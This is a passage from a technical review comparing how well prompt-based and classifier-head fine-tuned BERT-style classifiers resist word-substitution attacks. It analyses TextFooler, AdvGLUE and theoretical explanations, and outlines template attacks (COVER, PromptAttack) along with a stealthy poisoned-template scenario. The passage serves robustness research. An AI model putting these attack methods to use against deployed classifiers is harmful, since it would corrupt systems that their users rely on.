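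They attacked 1,000 test inputs per task and averaged the results over three random seeds. An attack could change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on the other tasks. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in percent, first for classifier-head fine-tuning and then for prompt-based fine-tuning.

| Task | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger (word swaps only) | BERT-Attack | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
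| SST-2 | 93.6 / 93.9 | 40.2 / 46.9 | 65.4 / 69.8 | 70.3 / 78.1 | 45.2 / 50.5 |
| AG News | 94.5 / 94.3 | 42.9 / 51.5 | 61.8 / 68.7 | 79.1 / 85.3 | 76.8 / 82.7 |
| BoolQ | 80.6 / 82.0 | 28.2 / 42.9 | 38.3 / 46.8 | 48.1 / 61.5 | 42.9 / 51.6 |
| DBPedia | 97.3 / 97.0 | 43.8 / 57.2 | 68.7 / 77.2 | 72.4 / 80.6 | 65.7 / 74.3 |
| MRPC | 87.9 / 88.4 | 41.5 / 44.8 | 50.2 / 56.6 | 61.1 / 68.8 | 51.7 / 57.3 |

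Prompt-based classifiers have higher robust accuracy than classifiers with a head in all 20 comparisons under attack, by 3.3 to 14.7 points and by about 8 on average. The largest gap is on BoolQ under TextFooler, where robust accuracy is 42.9% with prompts and 28.2% with a head. TextFooler overturned (80.6 − 28.2)/80.6 = 65% of the head's correct answers there and (82.0 − 42.9)/82.0 = 48% of the prompt-based classifier's. This attack success rate is 57% with a head and 50% with prompts on SST-2, and 53% and 49% on MRPC. The two methods' clean accuracies never differ by more than 1.4 points, so robust accuracy and attack success rate give the same ranking.

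The 3.3-point gap on MRPC would not be convincing alone, because an accuracy near 40% on 1,000 test inputs has a standard error of about 1.5 points from sampling. But chance is very unlikely to produce the same ranking 20 times on five tasks.

The limits on the attacks explain why these robust accuracies are much higher than those in the papers that introduced the attacks. A film-review sentence has about 20 words, so a 10% cap allows roughly two substitutions. Raman and colleagues also limited BERT-Attack to 100 queries per input and the misspelling attack to 300, because both are slow. In Li and colleagues' original experiments, BERT-Attack used 213 queries on average on AG News and cut a BERT classifier's accuracy to 10.6%. Raman and colleagues' BERT classifier with a head kept 78.1% accuracy on the same task. The query limit probably accounts for most of that difference. Raman and colleagues'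 results show that prompts help against an attacker who can make few changes or few queries. With looser limits, accuracy might fall close to zero for both kinds of classifier.

The experiment also favors prompts because MVP averages over four templates, while the classifier with a head makes a single prediction. With one template, MVP's robust accuracy on BoolQ under TextFooler is 35.9%, so about half of the 14.7-point gap remains. The difference in batch size may also favor prompts, though its effect on robustness is unclear. The heads were trained with batches of 32 examples and the prompts with batches of 8, at the same learning rate, so the prompt-based classifiers received four times as many weight updates per pass through the data.

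### Other backbones

Raman and colleagues tested BERT-base on three of the five tasks, and prompts again did better in all 12 comparisons. On BoolQ under TextFooler, robust accuracy was 31.1% with prompts and 21.8% with a head. Across these three tasks, the gap averaged 6.3 points for BERT-base and 8.1 for RoBERTa-base. They also report an advantage for prompts on GPT-2, a generative model.

These models are old, and no repeat of the comparison has turned up for newer encoders such as ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT. Recent work on word substitution usually tests defences for a single way of building the classifier. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) compares its defence with eleven others on BERT under TextFooler. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) tests a ModernBERT detector of AI-written text, trained on altered examples, against synonym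 swaps and paraphrases. Paraphrasing did far more damage. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, the detector caught only about half of the paraphrased AI texts. Neither paper compares prompts with heads, so it is unknown whether the advantage of prompts carries over to newer encoders or to attacks that rewrite whole sentences.

### Prompts compared with adversarial training

The usual defence against these attacks is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on examples altered to make them harder. Raman and colleagues used a form that needs little compute. For each example, they computed the direction in which a small change to the input vectors would most increase the loss, moved the vectors one step that way, and trained the classifier on the result. They left the template's vectors unchanged. For classifiers with a head, they also tested three defences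 that are more elaborate: FreeLB++, which takes many such steps; InfoBERT, which discourages the model from relying on noisy features; and AMDA, which creates extra examples by blending existing ones.

Plain prompt-based fine-tuning beat all four defended heads on SST-2, AG News and BoolQ under every attack. Its lead over the best of them averaged 2.7 points, but was only 0.1 against misspellings on SST-2. Raman and colleagues report that MVP takes about twice as much computation to train as an ordinary head, while earlier adversarial defences take five to ten times as much. With four templates, MVP also takes about 1.5 times as long to make predictions.

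Adversarial training and prompt-based fine-tuning work well together. On BoolQ under TextFooler, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 28.2% to 39.0% with a classifier head and from 42.9% to 52.2% with prompts. On DBPedia, robust accuracy rose from 43.8% to 56.1% with a head and from 57.2% to 82.7% with prompts. Clean accuracy hardly changed in either case. A developer who already trains adversarially still gains from switching to prompts, so prompts seem to provide something that adversarial training does not.

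### Small training sets and unfamiliar data

Xu and colleagues used AToP to attack prompt-based classifiers trained on 16 to 64 examples per class, far fewer than in a full dataset. Raman and colleagues tested whether the amount of data matters by training prompt-based and classifier-head models on random fractions of BoolQ and AG News, from 0.05% to 10%. The prompt-based models had higher robust accuracy at every fraction, and their relative advantage peaked at around 5% to 10% of the data. With 5% of AG News, or about 6,000 examples, a prompt-based model was about as robust as a classifier-head model trained on all 120,000.

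At the smallest sample sizes, part of this advantage arises because prompt-based fine-tuning learns the task better. A classifier that gets few answers right before an attack has low robust accuracy even if it is hard to fool. The smallest AG News sample has 60 examples, about 15 per class, and the classifier head barely learned the task from it. On BoolQ, a head trained on 200 examples did no better than guessing.

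Raman and colleagues also compared classifiers with equal clean accuracy, by plotting robust accuracy against clean accuracy for all the training sizes. At a given clean accuracy, the prompt-based classifiers were more robust on both tasks. This is stronger evidence than the comparison by training size because it does not depend on how quickly each method learns. Dataset size is also unlikely to explain the conflict with AToP, since prompts help against word substitution with both small and large training sets.

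Prompt-based classifiers seem to cope better with wording that differs from their training data, even when no one chose it to fool them. Raman and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 examples from one of five sentiment datasets and tested them on all five. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, average accuracy was 91.6% with prompts and 91.3% with a classifier head. When they came from different datasets, it was 89.2% with prompts and 86.7% with a head.

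### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

A successful attack shows a weakness in a classifier only if the correct label stays the same. If TextFooler turns a positive review into a negative one, a classifier that answers "negative" is right, but the experiment counts that answer as an error.

Raman and colleagues tested this on BoolQ. They gave machine learning graduate students 250 passages with questions, of which 83 were unaltered and 167 were successful TextFooler attacks. The students answered 85% of the unaltered questions correctly and 74% of the altered ones. Their average confidence fell from 90% to 75%. They identified 29% of the altered texts as altered, and wrongly identified 6% of the unaltered ones as altered.

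The drop from 85% to 74% gives a rough estimate of how many attacks were invalid. If the attack reversed the true answer in a share v of the altered texts, and students read all texts equally well, their score on the altered texts is 0.85(1 − v) + 0.15v, which equals 0.74 when v is about 16%. If invalid attacks instead made the answer unclear, so that students guessed, the score is 0.85(1 − v) + 0.5v and v is about 31%. Both estimates are imprecise because, with so few texts, the 11-point drop has a standard error of about 5 points.

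TextFooler had cut the accuracy of the attacked classifier, the adversarially trained version of MVP, from 81.7% to 54.0%. Discounting 16% to 31% of the successful attacks would raise robust accuracy to between 58% and 63%. Even these figures may be too high, because an attacker who had to preserve the answer might have found another substitution that worked. Raman and colleagues conclude that MVP is more robust than its scores suggest. The same is probably true of classifiers with a head, but the students saw no attacks on those, so the study cannot show whether removing invalid attacks would widen or narrow the gap between the two methods.

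Other studies give very different estimates of how often word substitution spoils a text, largely because they asked people different questions:

- Jin and colleagues had two people label original and altered texts. The labels agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs.
- Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler averaged 3.28. In one review, a "surprisingly romantic ride" had become a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".
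- Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed people single substitutions in context. Only 24% of TextFooler's scored above "somewhat agree" for preserving the meaning. Since most attacks change several words, they estimated that about 4% of successful attacks consist entirely of acceptable substitutions.
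- Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label the sentiment of whole texts. They gave the correct label to 88.8% of original texts, 85.9% of TextFooler's and 71.1% of BERT-Attack's.

Hauser and colleagues' 4% reflects a stricter standard than a classifier comparison needs, since a review can contain an odd substitute and still be plainly negative. Dyrmishi and colleagues' question is more relevant here, and their figures suggest that most TextFooler attacks on sentiment classifiers are valid tests. BERT-Attack changes the apparent label more often, so robust accuracies under it are probably less reliable. On BoolQ, a single word in the passage can decide the answer, which may be why the students' accuracy fell further than that of Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers.

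The similarity limits also affect the attack's strength. Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's limits until people agreed that the meaning survived, and added a grammar check. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Raman and colleagues kept the default limits of the code library they used. According to *TextAttack* (2020), which describes that library, its version of TextFooler accepts substitutes with a word similarity as low as 0.5, while Jin and colleagues required 0.7. Part of the measured advantage of prompts could therefore come from substitutions that a careful attacker would reject. Repeating the comparison under stricter limits would show how much of the advantage remains.

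### Attacks on the template

A prompt-based classifier also has a template, which a classifier with a head lacks. Two attacks alter this template and leave the user's text unchanged.

In *COVER*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who can edit the template before each prediction but sees only the classifier's answers. They wrote ten rules for damaging a template. Some misspell its words, one moves the blank, and others swap or add words. The first attempt always adds negative words, turning "The sentiment is [MASK]" into something like "sad The sentiment is little [MASK] sad". If that fails, the attack applies further rules at random, for up to 30 rounds. It records which damaged templates have worked and tries the best two first on later texts.

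Tan and colleagues tested COVER on eight two-class tasks, with classifiers fine-tuned on 8 examples (8-shot). The attack's average success rate was 96% on BERT-base, 94% on RoBERTa-base and 75% on RoBERTa-large. On RoBERTa-large it ranged from 28% on one hate-speech dataset to almost 100% on SST-2.

These rates are weak evidence of how robust the classifiers are. Adding "little" before the blank can reverse which label word is correct. For a positive review, "the sentiment is good" is true, but "the sentiment is little good" is false. A model that interpreted the new template correctly would then be marked wrong. The classifiers' average clean accuracy was also only 62.5% to 83%, depending on the task, and the attack had many tries at each text.

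*PromptAttack* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker with full access to the model. AutoPrompt uses gradients to search for a template that makes a model more accurate, and *PromptAttack* adapts it to search for five tokens that make the model less accurate. One resulting template reads "Cue imperfect packets perfume Ner [MASK]". On SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, accuracy fell from 89.8% with AutoPrompt's template to 33.0% with the most harmful one. With BERT, it fell from 82.3% to 44.6%.

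Most of the harmful templates left accuracy between 42% and 50%, close to guessing on a balanced two-class task, so they seem to make the model's answers useless without letting the attacker control them. Shi and colleagues chose the final template for one of their search methods by its accuracy on the test set, which exaggerates the damage. They don't describe fine-tuning the model's weights, so their results may not carry over to a model that has learned the task with a particular template.

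The person who writes a film review normally cannot carry out either attack, because the developer's software adds the template after the review arrives. An attacker would need access to that software, and could then do as much harm to a classifier with a head, for example by changing the head's weights or swapping the names of the two classes. Neither paper compares its attack with such tampering or tests a classifier with a head.

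An attacker could more realistically reach developers through templates they copy from others. Raman and colleagues took some of their templates from a public collection, or based them on it, and a malicious contributor could publish a harmful template there. But a developer who fine-tunes with a template and then measures clean accuracy would notice one as harmful as those in *PromptAttack*. To escape notice, a template would have to work normally on most inputs and fail only on those the attacker chose, which neither attack attempts.

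## Results on AdvGLUE, a fixed set of adversarial examples

AdvGLUE tests every classifier on the same sentences, and the advantage of prompts is much less clear there than under live word-substitution attacks. In the main comparison, Nookala and colleagues concluded that the prompting method LM-BFF is less robust than classifier-head fine-tuning, and that the prompting methods PET and iPET are more robust than a head trained on full datasets. Both conclusions depend on how they score robustness and which head they compare against.

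### How the set was built

Wang and colleagues covered five GLUE tasks. SST-2 is the film-review task. In QQP, the model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In RTE and MNLI, it decides whether the second of two texts follows from the first. MNLI has three classes because the second text can also contradict the first or be neutral. Its test data is split into MNLI-m, which comes from the same kinds of source as the training data, and MNLI-mm, which comes from other kinds.

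AdvGLUE uses 14 attack methods. Five change individual words, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which introduces misspellings. Five paraphrase whole sentences or add distractions to them, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true". The other four are sets of examples that people wrote or generated from handwritten templates, such as "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying." Of the 4,978 test examples, 51% come from word-level attacks, 34% from sentence-level attacks and 15% from the human-made sets.

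A word-level example had to fool all three stand-in classifiers and change no more than 15% of the words. Five crowd workers then labelled it, and Wang and colleagues kept it only if at least four chose the original label.

Wang and colleagues say that around 90% of the automatic examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but their filtering statistics give a lower figure. Depending on the task, 90% to 95% of the word-level examples failed a filtering step, but most failed before anyone had read them. On SST-2, 62% failed to fool all three stand-in models and another 16% changed too many words. The annotators rejected a further 12%, about half of the examples they saw. Across the five tasks, they rejected 53% to 71% of the word-level examples they saw.

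That is still a high rate, and it supports the doubts about whether word substitution preserves meaning. The annotators rejected a smaller share of the misspellings. On SST-2, they rejected about 22% of the TextBugger examples they saw and 63% of the TextFooler ones.

### Three prompting methods and two heads

Nookala and colleagues used ALBERT-xxlarge, a variant of BERT with 235 million parameters. They counted the two parts of MNLI separately, giving six tasks in total. They compared three prompting methods, each trained on 64 labelled examples per class, with classifier-head fine-tuning on the same number of examples and on the full datasets.

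LM-BFF, Gao and colleagues' method, uses a single template and adds one solved example per class to the input. For instance, the classifier might receive "No reason to watch it. It was [MASK]." along with a similar positive review ending in "It was great." and a negative one ending in "It was terrible." At prediction time, LM-BFF repeats this with different solved examples and combines the results.

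PET (Pattern-Exploiting Training) leaves out the solved examples. It fine-tunes several models, each with its own template and label words, and combines their predictions. Nookala and colleagues used four models for each task.

iPET adds unlabelled text. Models trained on the labelled examples guess the classes of some unlabelled texts, and the next generation of models trains on those guesses as well. Nookala and colleagues ran three generations with up to 500 unlabelled texts. They trained two models per generation, each on its own sample of 64 labelled examples per class, and used each model's guesses to train the other's successor.

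The table gives averages over the six tasks, in percent. The last column shows how much of each classifier's advantage over random guessing remains on AdvGLUE. This column does not come from Nookala and colleagues.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AdvGLUE accuracy | Relative drop | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, full datasets | 91.7 | 59.3 | 35.3 | 31 |
| Head, 64 per class | 66.2 | 50.9 | 23.1 | 30 |
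| LM-BFF, 64 per class | 81.4 | 51.3 | 36.9 | 19 |
| PET, 64 per class | 78.6 | 57.2 | 27.2 | 37 |
| iPET, 64 per class per model | 80.8 | 58.1 | 28.1 | 38 |

The full-data head has the highest AdvGLUE accuracy of the five. The few-shot head has the lowest accuracy but also the smallest relative drop, while LM-BFF has the largest drop.

The choice of classifier head as the baseline matters just as much. Nookala and colleagues found that PET and iPET are more robust than classifier-head fine-tuning, which holds for relative drop when the baseline is the full-data head. Compared with the few-shot head, PET and iPET have a larger relative drop but higher accuracy on AdvGLUE. The few-shot head is the better baseline for judging the effect of prompts, because the full-data head differs from PET and iPET in amount of training data as well as design.

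Their text also differs from their table in two places. They write that LM-BFF has a larger relative drop than the full-data head on four of the six tasks, but by accuracy the table shows this on only three (SST-2, QQP and RTE). For QQP they also report F1, a score that balances missed matches against false ones, and by F1 LM-BFF has the smaller drop. They also write that the few-shot head has a smaller drop than LM-BFF on five tasks, but the table shows this on all six.

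### Subtracting chance

The few-shot head's relative drop is small partly because the head had learned little. On RTE, which has two classes, guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The head scored 56.9% on clean examples and 53.3% on AdvGLUE. This relative drop of 6.3% is the smallest in the experiment, but the head lost about half of its small advantage over guessing.

One correction is to subtract the accuracy of random guessing from both scores before comparing them:

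share kept = (adversarial accuracy − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance)

On MNLI-m, which has three classes, chance accuracy is about 33.3%. The few-shot head fell from 52.3% to 37.7%, and LM-BFF fell from 76.7% to 47.1%. The head looks more robust by relative drop (27.9% compared with 38.6%), but LM-BFF looks more robust after correcting for chance. LM-BFF kept (47.1 − 33.3)/(76.7 − 33.3) = 32% of its above-chance accuracy, and the head kept (37.7 − 33.3)/(52.3 − 33.3) = 23%.

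Most of the other tasks do not show this reversal. On QNLI the two methods are about equal, with the head keeping 36% and LM-BFF 37%. On the other four tasks the few-shot head keeps more, and on QQP LM-BFF's accuracy fell to 46.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Averaged over all six tasks, the head keeps 30% and LM-BFF 19%. LM-BFF's poor result is therefore not just a side effect of measuring the relative drop. Its clean accuracy is 15 points higher than the few-shot head's, yet their accuracy on AdvGLUE is almost identical.

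After the correction, the few-shot head no longer leads the other methods. It keeps about as much of its accuracy as the full-data head and less than PET and iPET. The corrected figures are still rough, because accuracy can fall below chance on sentences chosen to fool classifiers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, BERT-large with a head scored only 33% on the two-class SST-2 sentences.

### Which sentences, and how many

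Nookala and colleagues label their AdvGLUE scores as test-set results, but the few-shot scores probably come from the development set. Wang and colleagues split the examples roughly 9 to 1 into test and development sets and published only the development set, so researchers had to upload their models to get test scores. According to the AdvGLUE website, the test set became public in January 2024, after Nookala and colleagues published their paper.

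The scores are further evidence that the results come from the development set. According to Wang and colleagues' dataset page, that set has 738 examples: 148 for SST-2, 78 for QQP, 121 for MNLI-m, 162 for MNLI-mm, 148 for QNLI and 81 for RTE. With so few examples per task, an accuracy averaged over five runs can take only certain values. All twelve accuracies for the few-shot head and LM-BFF are among those values, which would happen by coincidence only about one time in 500.

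The scores for the full-data head, however, match the clean and adversarial scores that Wang and colleagues had already published for ALBERT-xxlarge, apart from rounding. Those published scores came from the hidden test set, so Nookala and colleagues seem to have compared scores from two different sets of sentences. Wang and colleagues made the split at random, so neither set should be much harder than the other, but results on the smaller one are noisy.

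With accuracy near 50%, the standard error from sampling is about 4 points on MNLI-mm, 6 on QQP, and 1.9 for the average over the six tasks. The standard error of the difference between two methods' averages is at most about 2.7 points, and smaller if the methods tend to fail on the same sentences. Random variation between training runs adds more noise, especially for the few-shot head, whose MNLI-m accuracy on AdvGLUE had a standard deviation of 9.3 points across runs.

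LM-BFF's lead of 0.4 points over the few-shot head is therefore meaningless. PET and iPET lead that head by 6.3 and 7.2 points, and those differences are probably real. PET beat the few-shot head on all six tasks, and iPET beat it on five. The full-data head's lead of one or two points over PET and iPET is too small to rank the three.

### Why PET and iPET did better than LM-BFF

Nookala and colleagues credit PET's result to its use of several templates, which they think makes the combined prediction less sensitive to changes in the input. This fits the gain Raman and colleagues got from averaging over templates in MVP. But other differences between PET and LM-BFF could also contribute to the 5.9-point gap. Only LM-BFF adds solved examples to each input. LM-BFF trained for 1,000 steps, while each PET model trained for 250. On SST-2, LM-BFF used the label words "great" and "terrible", while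 PET used "good" and "bad".

The experiment doesn't include the plainest form of prompt-based fine-tuning, which uses one template and no solved examples, so LM-BFF's weak result could be due to its solved examples rather than to prompting in general.

Nookala and colleagues suggest that iPET is more robust because unlabelled text exposes it to more varied sentences, and they cite earlier work on images in which unlabelled data improved robustness. However, iPET's two models each had their own 64 labelled examples per class, so iPET could use up to twice as many labels as LM-BFF. When they doubled LM-BFF's examples from 64 to 128 per class, its AdvGLUE accuracy rose by 4.7 points on SST-2 and 4.6 on MNLI-m. iPET leads LM-BFF by 11.8 and 13.2 points on these tasks, so extra labels might account for more than a third of its lead.

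iPET also did hardly better than PET, which used no unlabelled text. The gap of 0.9 points between their averages is well within the noise.

### More examples, larger models and other backbones

Nookala and colleagues varied the training and the backbone for LM-BFF on SST-2 and MNLI-m. They did not repeat these tests with classifier-head fine-tuning, so the results show what affects the robustness of a prompt-based classifier but not whether the same changes would help a classifier with a head as much.

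| Examples per class | SST-2: clean | SST-2: AdvGLUE | SST-2: relative drop | MNLI-m: clean | MNLI-m: AdvGLUE | MNLI-m: relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 92.6 | 56.5 | 39.0 | 69.1 | 49.1 | 28.9 |
| 64 | 94.0 | 54.1 | 42.4 | 76.7 | 47.1 | 38.6 |
| 256 | 94.7 | 63.1 | 33.4 | 83.2 | 53.6 | 35.6 |

They report that more examples slightly reduce the relative drop on both tasks. This holds for SST-2 between 16 and 256 examples, but on MNLI-m the drop grew from 28.9% to 35.6%, because clean accuracy rose by 14 points and AdvGLUE accuracy by less than 5. They used 64 examples for the main comparison, the setting where LM-BFF has its lowest AdvGLUE accuracy on both tasks. This dip may be noise, since each task has only 121 to 148 sentences, but it still lowers LM-BFF's score in the main table.

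Larger models had higher AdvGLUE accuracy. From the smallest ALBERT (12 million parameters) to the largest, accuracy rose from 34.2% to 54.1% on SST-2 and from 32.9%, about what guessing would give, to 47.1% on MNLI-m. The relative drop shrank from 60% to 42% on SST-2 but stayed close to 40% throughout on MNLI-m. Even so, Nookala and colleagues again describe the trend as consistent across the two tasks.

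The choice of backbone also made a large difference. With LM-BFF, RoBERTa-large scored 58.8% on the SST-2 part of AdvGLUE and BERT-large 29.9%, though their clean accuracies were only 3.7 points apart. ALBERT-xxlarge scored 54.1%. On MNLI-m, ALBERT-xxlarge scored 51.6% in this experiment but 47.1% in the main results, with what should be the same method, model and number of examples. This 4.5-point gap is another reason to ignore small differences in these tables.

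### Whether the set is biased against heads

AdvGLUE's examples were selected because they fooled the stand-in classifiers, which could favor prompt-based models if the stand-ins had classifier heads. Wang and colleagues describe the stand-ins only as BERT and RoBERTa models trained on GLUE, but they almost certainly had heads, the standard design at the time. The selection affects the word-level and paraphrased examples, about 65% of the test set.

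Wang and colleagues answer general concerns about this kind of selection by pointing out that ELECTRA, which was pretrained differently, averaged 41.7%, below RoBERTa-large's 50.2%. But ELECTRA matched or beat RoBERTa-large on SST-2, QNLI and QQP. Its low average comes from scores far below chance on RTE (23.0%) and the two parts of MNLI (14.6% and 20.2%). A mix-up in the order of the labels could also produce such scores. With the two RTE labels swapped, ELECTRA would score 77%, close to the 73% and 79% of the two best models. ELECTRA's result is therefore weak evidence that the examples expose weaknesses common to all models.

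Comparing LM-BFF with classifier heads fine-tuned on the full training data, using the same backbones, gives a more direct check. The table combines AdvGLUE accuracies from Nookala and colleagues' backbone experiment with those Wang and colleagues report for classifier heads.

| Backbone | SST-2: LM-BFF, 64 per class | SST-2: head, full data | MNLI-m: LM-BFF, 64 per class | MNLI-m: head, full data |
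|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 29.9 | 33.0 | 35.5 | 28.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 58.8 | 58.5 | 53.5 | 50.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 54.1 | 66.8 | 51.6 | 51.8 |

The BERT and RoBERTa heads differ from the stand-ins mainly in their random seeds, so a strong bias should hurt these heads badly. But LM-BFF does only slightly better than the heads on average with these two backbones, and it does worse on SST-2 with BERT. Most sentences that fool a head evidently fool a prompt-based classifier too.

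The results show signs of a weaker bias. LM-BFF roughly matches the heads on BERT and RoBERTa with a tiny fraction of their training data, but on ALBERT, which Wang and colleagues did not use as a stand-in, it falls well behind on SST-2. The LM-BFF scores probably come from the small development set, which would give each a standard error of about 4 points, so this pattern could be due to chance. Any such bias would favor prompts, so it cannot explain why LM-BFF did poorly in the main comparison.

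### Other models on AdvGLUE

No other study found so far compares prompt-based and classifier-head fine-tuning on AdvGLUE with the same backbone. Wang and colleagues did test T5, which writes the class name as text and so needs no new head. It averaged 56.8%, above RoBERTa-large but below ALBERT (59.2%) and DeBERTa (60.9%) with classifier heads. The models differ in size and pretraining, so these scores are weak evidence about the effect of the head.

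Changes to pretraining can also raise scores. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) describes extra pretraining on adversarially altered inputs. BERT-base scored 8.4 points higher on MNLI-m with this method than with the same number of extra steps of ordinary masked-word training. The method also raised DeBERTa-large's score on the AdvGLUE leaderboard to 62.5%, a record at the time. The last entry on the leaderboard, from July 2022, scored 65.5%.

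Later work mostly tests generative models that follow written instructions. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE without any fine-tuning. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) used a successor, AdvGLUE++, to test compressed language models on SST-2, QQP and MNLI. *aiXamine* (2025), a broader set of safety tests, found that larger models did better on clean inputs but lost much of that advantage on altered ones. No AdvGLUE scores were found for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. Such scores would be hard to interpret because the test set and its labels have been public since January 2024 and may be in those models' training data.

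## Theory of how far each method moves the pretrained model

The usual explanation for the trigger results is that classifier-head fine-tuning moves the backbone further from its pretrained state than prompt-based fine-tuning does. A trigger found on the public model would then keep working after prompt-based fine-tuning and fail after classifier-head fine-tuning. Two theories developed for other purposes bear on this explanation. Feature distortion theory explains why fine-tuned image classifiers can do badly on unfamiliar images, and kernel theory explains why fine-tuning a large model on a few dozen examples works at all.

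### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the head on a frozen backbone. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on images like the training data (85.1% against 82.9%) but less accurate on ten test sets with a different kind of image, such as photographs after training on sketches (59.3% against 66.2%).

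They explain this with a two-layer linear network, f(x) = vᵀBx, where B stands for the backbone and v for the head. The features of an input x are Bx. One training step on an example x with correct answer y changes the features of any other input z by

−2η (vᵀBx − y)(xᵀz) v

where η is the learning rate. The features move along the direction of the head's weights v. The size of the move depends on the current error and on how much z overlaps with x. A new head makes large errors and its weights point in an arbitrary direction, so the early steps can alter useful features in ways that have nothing to do with the task. Inputs that share nothing with the training data keep their old features, but the head adapts to the altered ones.

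An invented example shows how full fine-tuning can distort scores for wording absent from the training data. Suppose x₁ measures praise in common wording, x₂ measures praise in rare wording, and the correct score for a review is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained backbone already computes this sum as its single feature, so the ideal head multiplies it by 1. The training reviews contain only common wording. Linear probing learns this multiplier and scores every review correctly. Full fine-tuning from a multiplier of 0.2 changes the head and the backbone together, and training stops when common wording gets the right score. By then the multiplier is about 0.79 and the backbone's weight on common wording has grown to 1.26. The weight on rare wording is still 1, so praise in rare wording counts for only 0.79.

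The result is almost the same if the multiplier starts at zero. A zero head sends no gradient into the backbone on the first step, so misleading gradients from random weights cannot be the whole problem. The head also starts far from its ideal value, and the backbone changes while the head is learning. Kumar and colleagues' theorem covers both random and zero heads. Its lower bound on the error for unfamiliar inputs grows with the gap between the starting head and the ideal one.

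Their remedy is to train the head alone first and then fine-tune the whole model. This gave 85.7% accuracy on familiar images and 68.9% on unfamiliar ones, better than either head-only training or ordinary fine-tuning. On a dataset of animal photographs, the features moved 17 to 19 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning.

A prompt may have a similar effect, because the label words already give the classifier a sensible output layer. Kumar and colleagues suggest a similar approach for CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. Developers could initialize the head with the classifier that CLIP builds from class names without further training, and then fine-tune the whole model.

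Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to Transformers, the type of network that BERT and RoBERTa use. In their approximation, fine-tuning changes the features of an input x by

η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ

where V₀ is the starting head, δᵢ is the gap between the correct label and the predicted probabilities on training example i, and Θ(x, xᵢ) describes how a training step on example i affects the features of x. Probing first makes the gaps smaller. It also makes the head's weights larger, and with larger weights a small change in the features is enough to change the scores.

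Prompts reduce the starting error on some tasks much more than on others. A new two-class head that gives each class a probability near 50% has an average error of about 0.5. Malladi and colleagues measured this error for RoBERTa-base with prompts, before any fine-tuning. It was 0.32 on SST-2 and 0.26 on a set of customer reviews, but no better than a new head's on tasks that compare two sentences (0.48 on QNLI and RTE, and 0.56 on MRPC).

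In Raman and colleagues' experiments with RoBERTa-base, prompts raised robust accuracy by about 6 points on both MRPC and SST-2, averaged over the four attacks. If a low starting error were the main reason that prompts resist word substitution, they should have helped much less on MRPC. This is only a rough check, because the templates were different and the training sets much larger, but it counts against the simplest version of the explanation.

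### Kernel behaviour

Malladi and colleagues asked when fine-tuning changes a model so little that a linear approximation describes it. They say that training shows kernel behaviour if it has two properties:

- Linearization: each training step changes the classifier's score by about as much as the gradient predicts, f(x; θ_t) − f(x; θ_{t−1}) ≈ ⟨∇f(x; θ_{t−1}), θ_t − θ_{t−1}⟩, where θ_t stands for all the weights after step t.
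- Fixed features: the gradient ∇f(x; θ_t) stays close to its value before fine-tuning, ∇f(x; θ₀).

("Features" here means these gradients, whereas Kumar and colleagues use the word for the backbone's output vectors.) If both properties hold, the fine-tuned score is the pretrained score plus a linear correction:

f(x; θ_tuned) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ_tuned − θ₀⟩

The correction is also a weighted sum over the training examples. With plain gradient descent, a step on example xᵢ changes the score of x in proportion to K(x, xᵢ) = ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀)⟩. This inner product, the neural tangent kernel, measures how similar the pretrained model's gradients are on the two inputs. If the film review "No reason to watch it" is similar in this sense to a negative training review, a step on the training review moves both scores in the same direction. K depends only on the pretrained model, so one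 can compute it before fine-tuning and use it to train a separate kernel classifier.

Malladi and colleagues prove that prompt-based fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour under certain conditions, the most important being that the task is "natural" for the pretrained model. A task is natural if, when wider and wider versions of the same network are pretrained, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output goes to zero on every example before any fine-tuning. A wide enough model would therefore already fill the blank correctly and with near certainty. The template and label words count as part of the task, so a bad template can make an easy task unnatural.

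A randomly initialized head cannot meet this condition. Its first scores are arbitrary however good the backbone is, so the derivative does not vanish. Classifier-head fine-tuning may still show kernel behaviour, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The condition is also hard to check on real models. Malladi and colleagues compared the starting errors of RoBERTa-base and the wider RoBERTa-large on nine tasks. The error fell on four tasks, rose on three and stayed the same on two. These results offer little support for the assumption, though they are a poor test of width because RoBERTa-large also has more layers.

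### Kernel behaviour on 14 tasks

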